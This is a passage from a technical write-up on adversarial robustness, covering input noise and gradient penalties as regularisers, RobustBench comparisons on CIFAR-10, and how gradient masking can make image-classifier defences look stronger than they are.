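Noise thus penalises the squared input gradient and, more weakly, the curvature. It also shifts the average prediction by s²·trace(A), which a constant term in the model can offset. For a linear model, only the ridge regression penalty s²‖β‖² remains. In the example with β = (3, 4) and every entry of A equal to 1, noise with s = 0.1 adds an average gradient penalty of 0.41 and a curvature penalty of 0.0008.

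With Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and a constant in the model, this training multiplies the linear coefficients by 1/(1 + t) and the squared and cross terms by 1/(1 + t)², where t = s²/σ_x². For small t, the second-degree terms therefore shrink about twice as much. This helps if the true function is linear, because the second-degree terms then contain only fitted noise.

In the earlier case of 100 inputs, 100,000 samples, σ_x = σ_ξ = 1 and a linear truth with ‖β₁‖ = 1, adding input noise with s = 0.28 lowers the quadratic model's excess error from about 0.052 to 0.044 and its root-mean-square slope from 1.05 to 0.97. The linear model has fitted so little label noise that the same input noise makes it less accurate. Replacing the input noise with a penalty of 0.08 times the squared gradient gives almost the same results.

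Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack of the same length. With unlimited data, adversarial training against an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 shortens a true weight vector of length 1 by about 8 per cent in this setting. Random noise needs s ≈ 0.3 to shorten it equally, and the typical length of such noise is 3, thirty times the attacker's budget. The adversarial penalty is proportional to ε, but the noise penalty is proportional to s², and only a small part of random noise points along the gradient.

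Adversarial training multiplies the gradient by the residual, so it flattens a poorly fitting model more, whereas a squared-gradient penalty has the same strength regardless of the residuals. In the small example, the linear model's residuals are nearly three times as large as the quadratic model's, and a fixed gradient penalty doesn't adjust for that difference.

### Gradient penalties on images

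The penalties that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 date from 2019 and 2020 and act on the slope or curvature of the loss. The table compares them with adversarially trained networks of similar size from the same period. The entries come from different groups, so small differences mean little.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on curvature | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
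| Fast adversarial training | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Penalty on departure from linearity | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gradients trained to resemble images | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |

The curvature penalty gave real robustness, but less than adversarial training did at nearly the same clean accuracy. The linearity penalty did about as well as TRADES. It limits how far the loss departs from its tangent plane within the perturbation budget. Because it finds the largest departure with a search much like an attack, it is close to adversarial training. The last method mainly changes the gradient's pattern rather than its size, and it gave almost no protection at this budget.

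The top five leaderboard entries all rely on adversarial training with large amounts of synthetic data. The older penalty methods did not use such data, so comparing them with today's leaders would confuse the effect of the method with that of the data. In the comparison of networks from the same period, adversarial training does somewhat better than the curvature penalty and roughly as well as the linearity penalty.

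### When a small gradient is misleading

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average loss gradient closely predicted vulnerability in their networks. They tested small perturbations on one architecture. The relation can fail if a training method reduces the measured gradient without moving the decision boundary.

The simplest way to do this is to rescale the score, which leaves the boundary in place. For the linear classifier with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 5, the gradient of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), has length 1.34. Multiplying the score by 20 shrinks the loss gradient to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying it by 200 makes the loss gradient so small that it rounds to zero in single precision. An attack that follows the loss gradient then has no direction to take, but an attack on the score itself still works.

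The gradient can also be small at the input but larger nearby. Suppose that changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes a quadratic model's output by 0.1δ₁ + 10δ₂². The gradient at the input has length 0.1 and points along the first coordinate. With a budget of 0.1, a step in that direction changes the output by 0.01, but a step along the second coordinate changes it by 0.1. A gradient-based attack that starts at the input never moves along the second coordinate, because the slope in that direction is zero. PGD therefore usually starts from a random point near the input.

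Networks can learn such curvature during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step FGSM attacks. With a budget of 4/255, they reached 87.86 per cent accuracy on clean images and 61.58 per cent under AutoAttack. With 8/255, they still reached 84.89 per cent on clean images, but 0.00 per cent under AutoAttack. FGSM tests only one point at the edge of the budget, so a network can resist that attack and still fail at other points nearby. Even a 50-step PGD attack can overestimate robustness. One network in the paper scored 51.31 per cent against it and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack.

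Some defences make the gradient useless without flattening the model. RobustBench lists several whose AutoAttack scores fell when researchers adapted the attack to them:

| Defence added to an adversarially trained network | AutoAttack | Adapted attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
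| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse removes small variations of the network's internal features around their mean, which makes the output locally flat. The adapted attack replaces this step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. For the neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation, the researchers reused perturbations computed on the original network. All three defences seemed to improve robustness by 1 to 5 percentage points, but under the adapted attacks the defended networks were less robust than the original ones. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse's RobustBench score fell from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent, just below the original network's 42.67.

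The input gradient of a linear or quadratic model has an exact formula, so a hidden gradient is easier to rule out. By the earlier bound, no attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the output by more than ε‖β + 2Ax‖ + ε²‖A‖.
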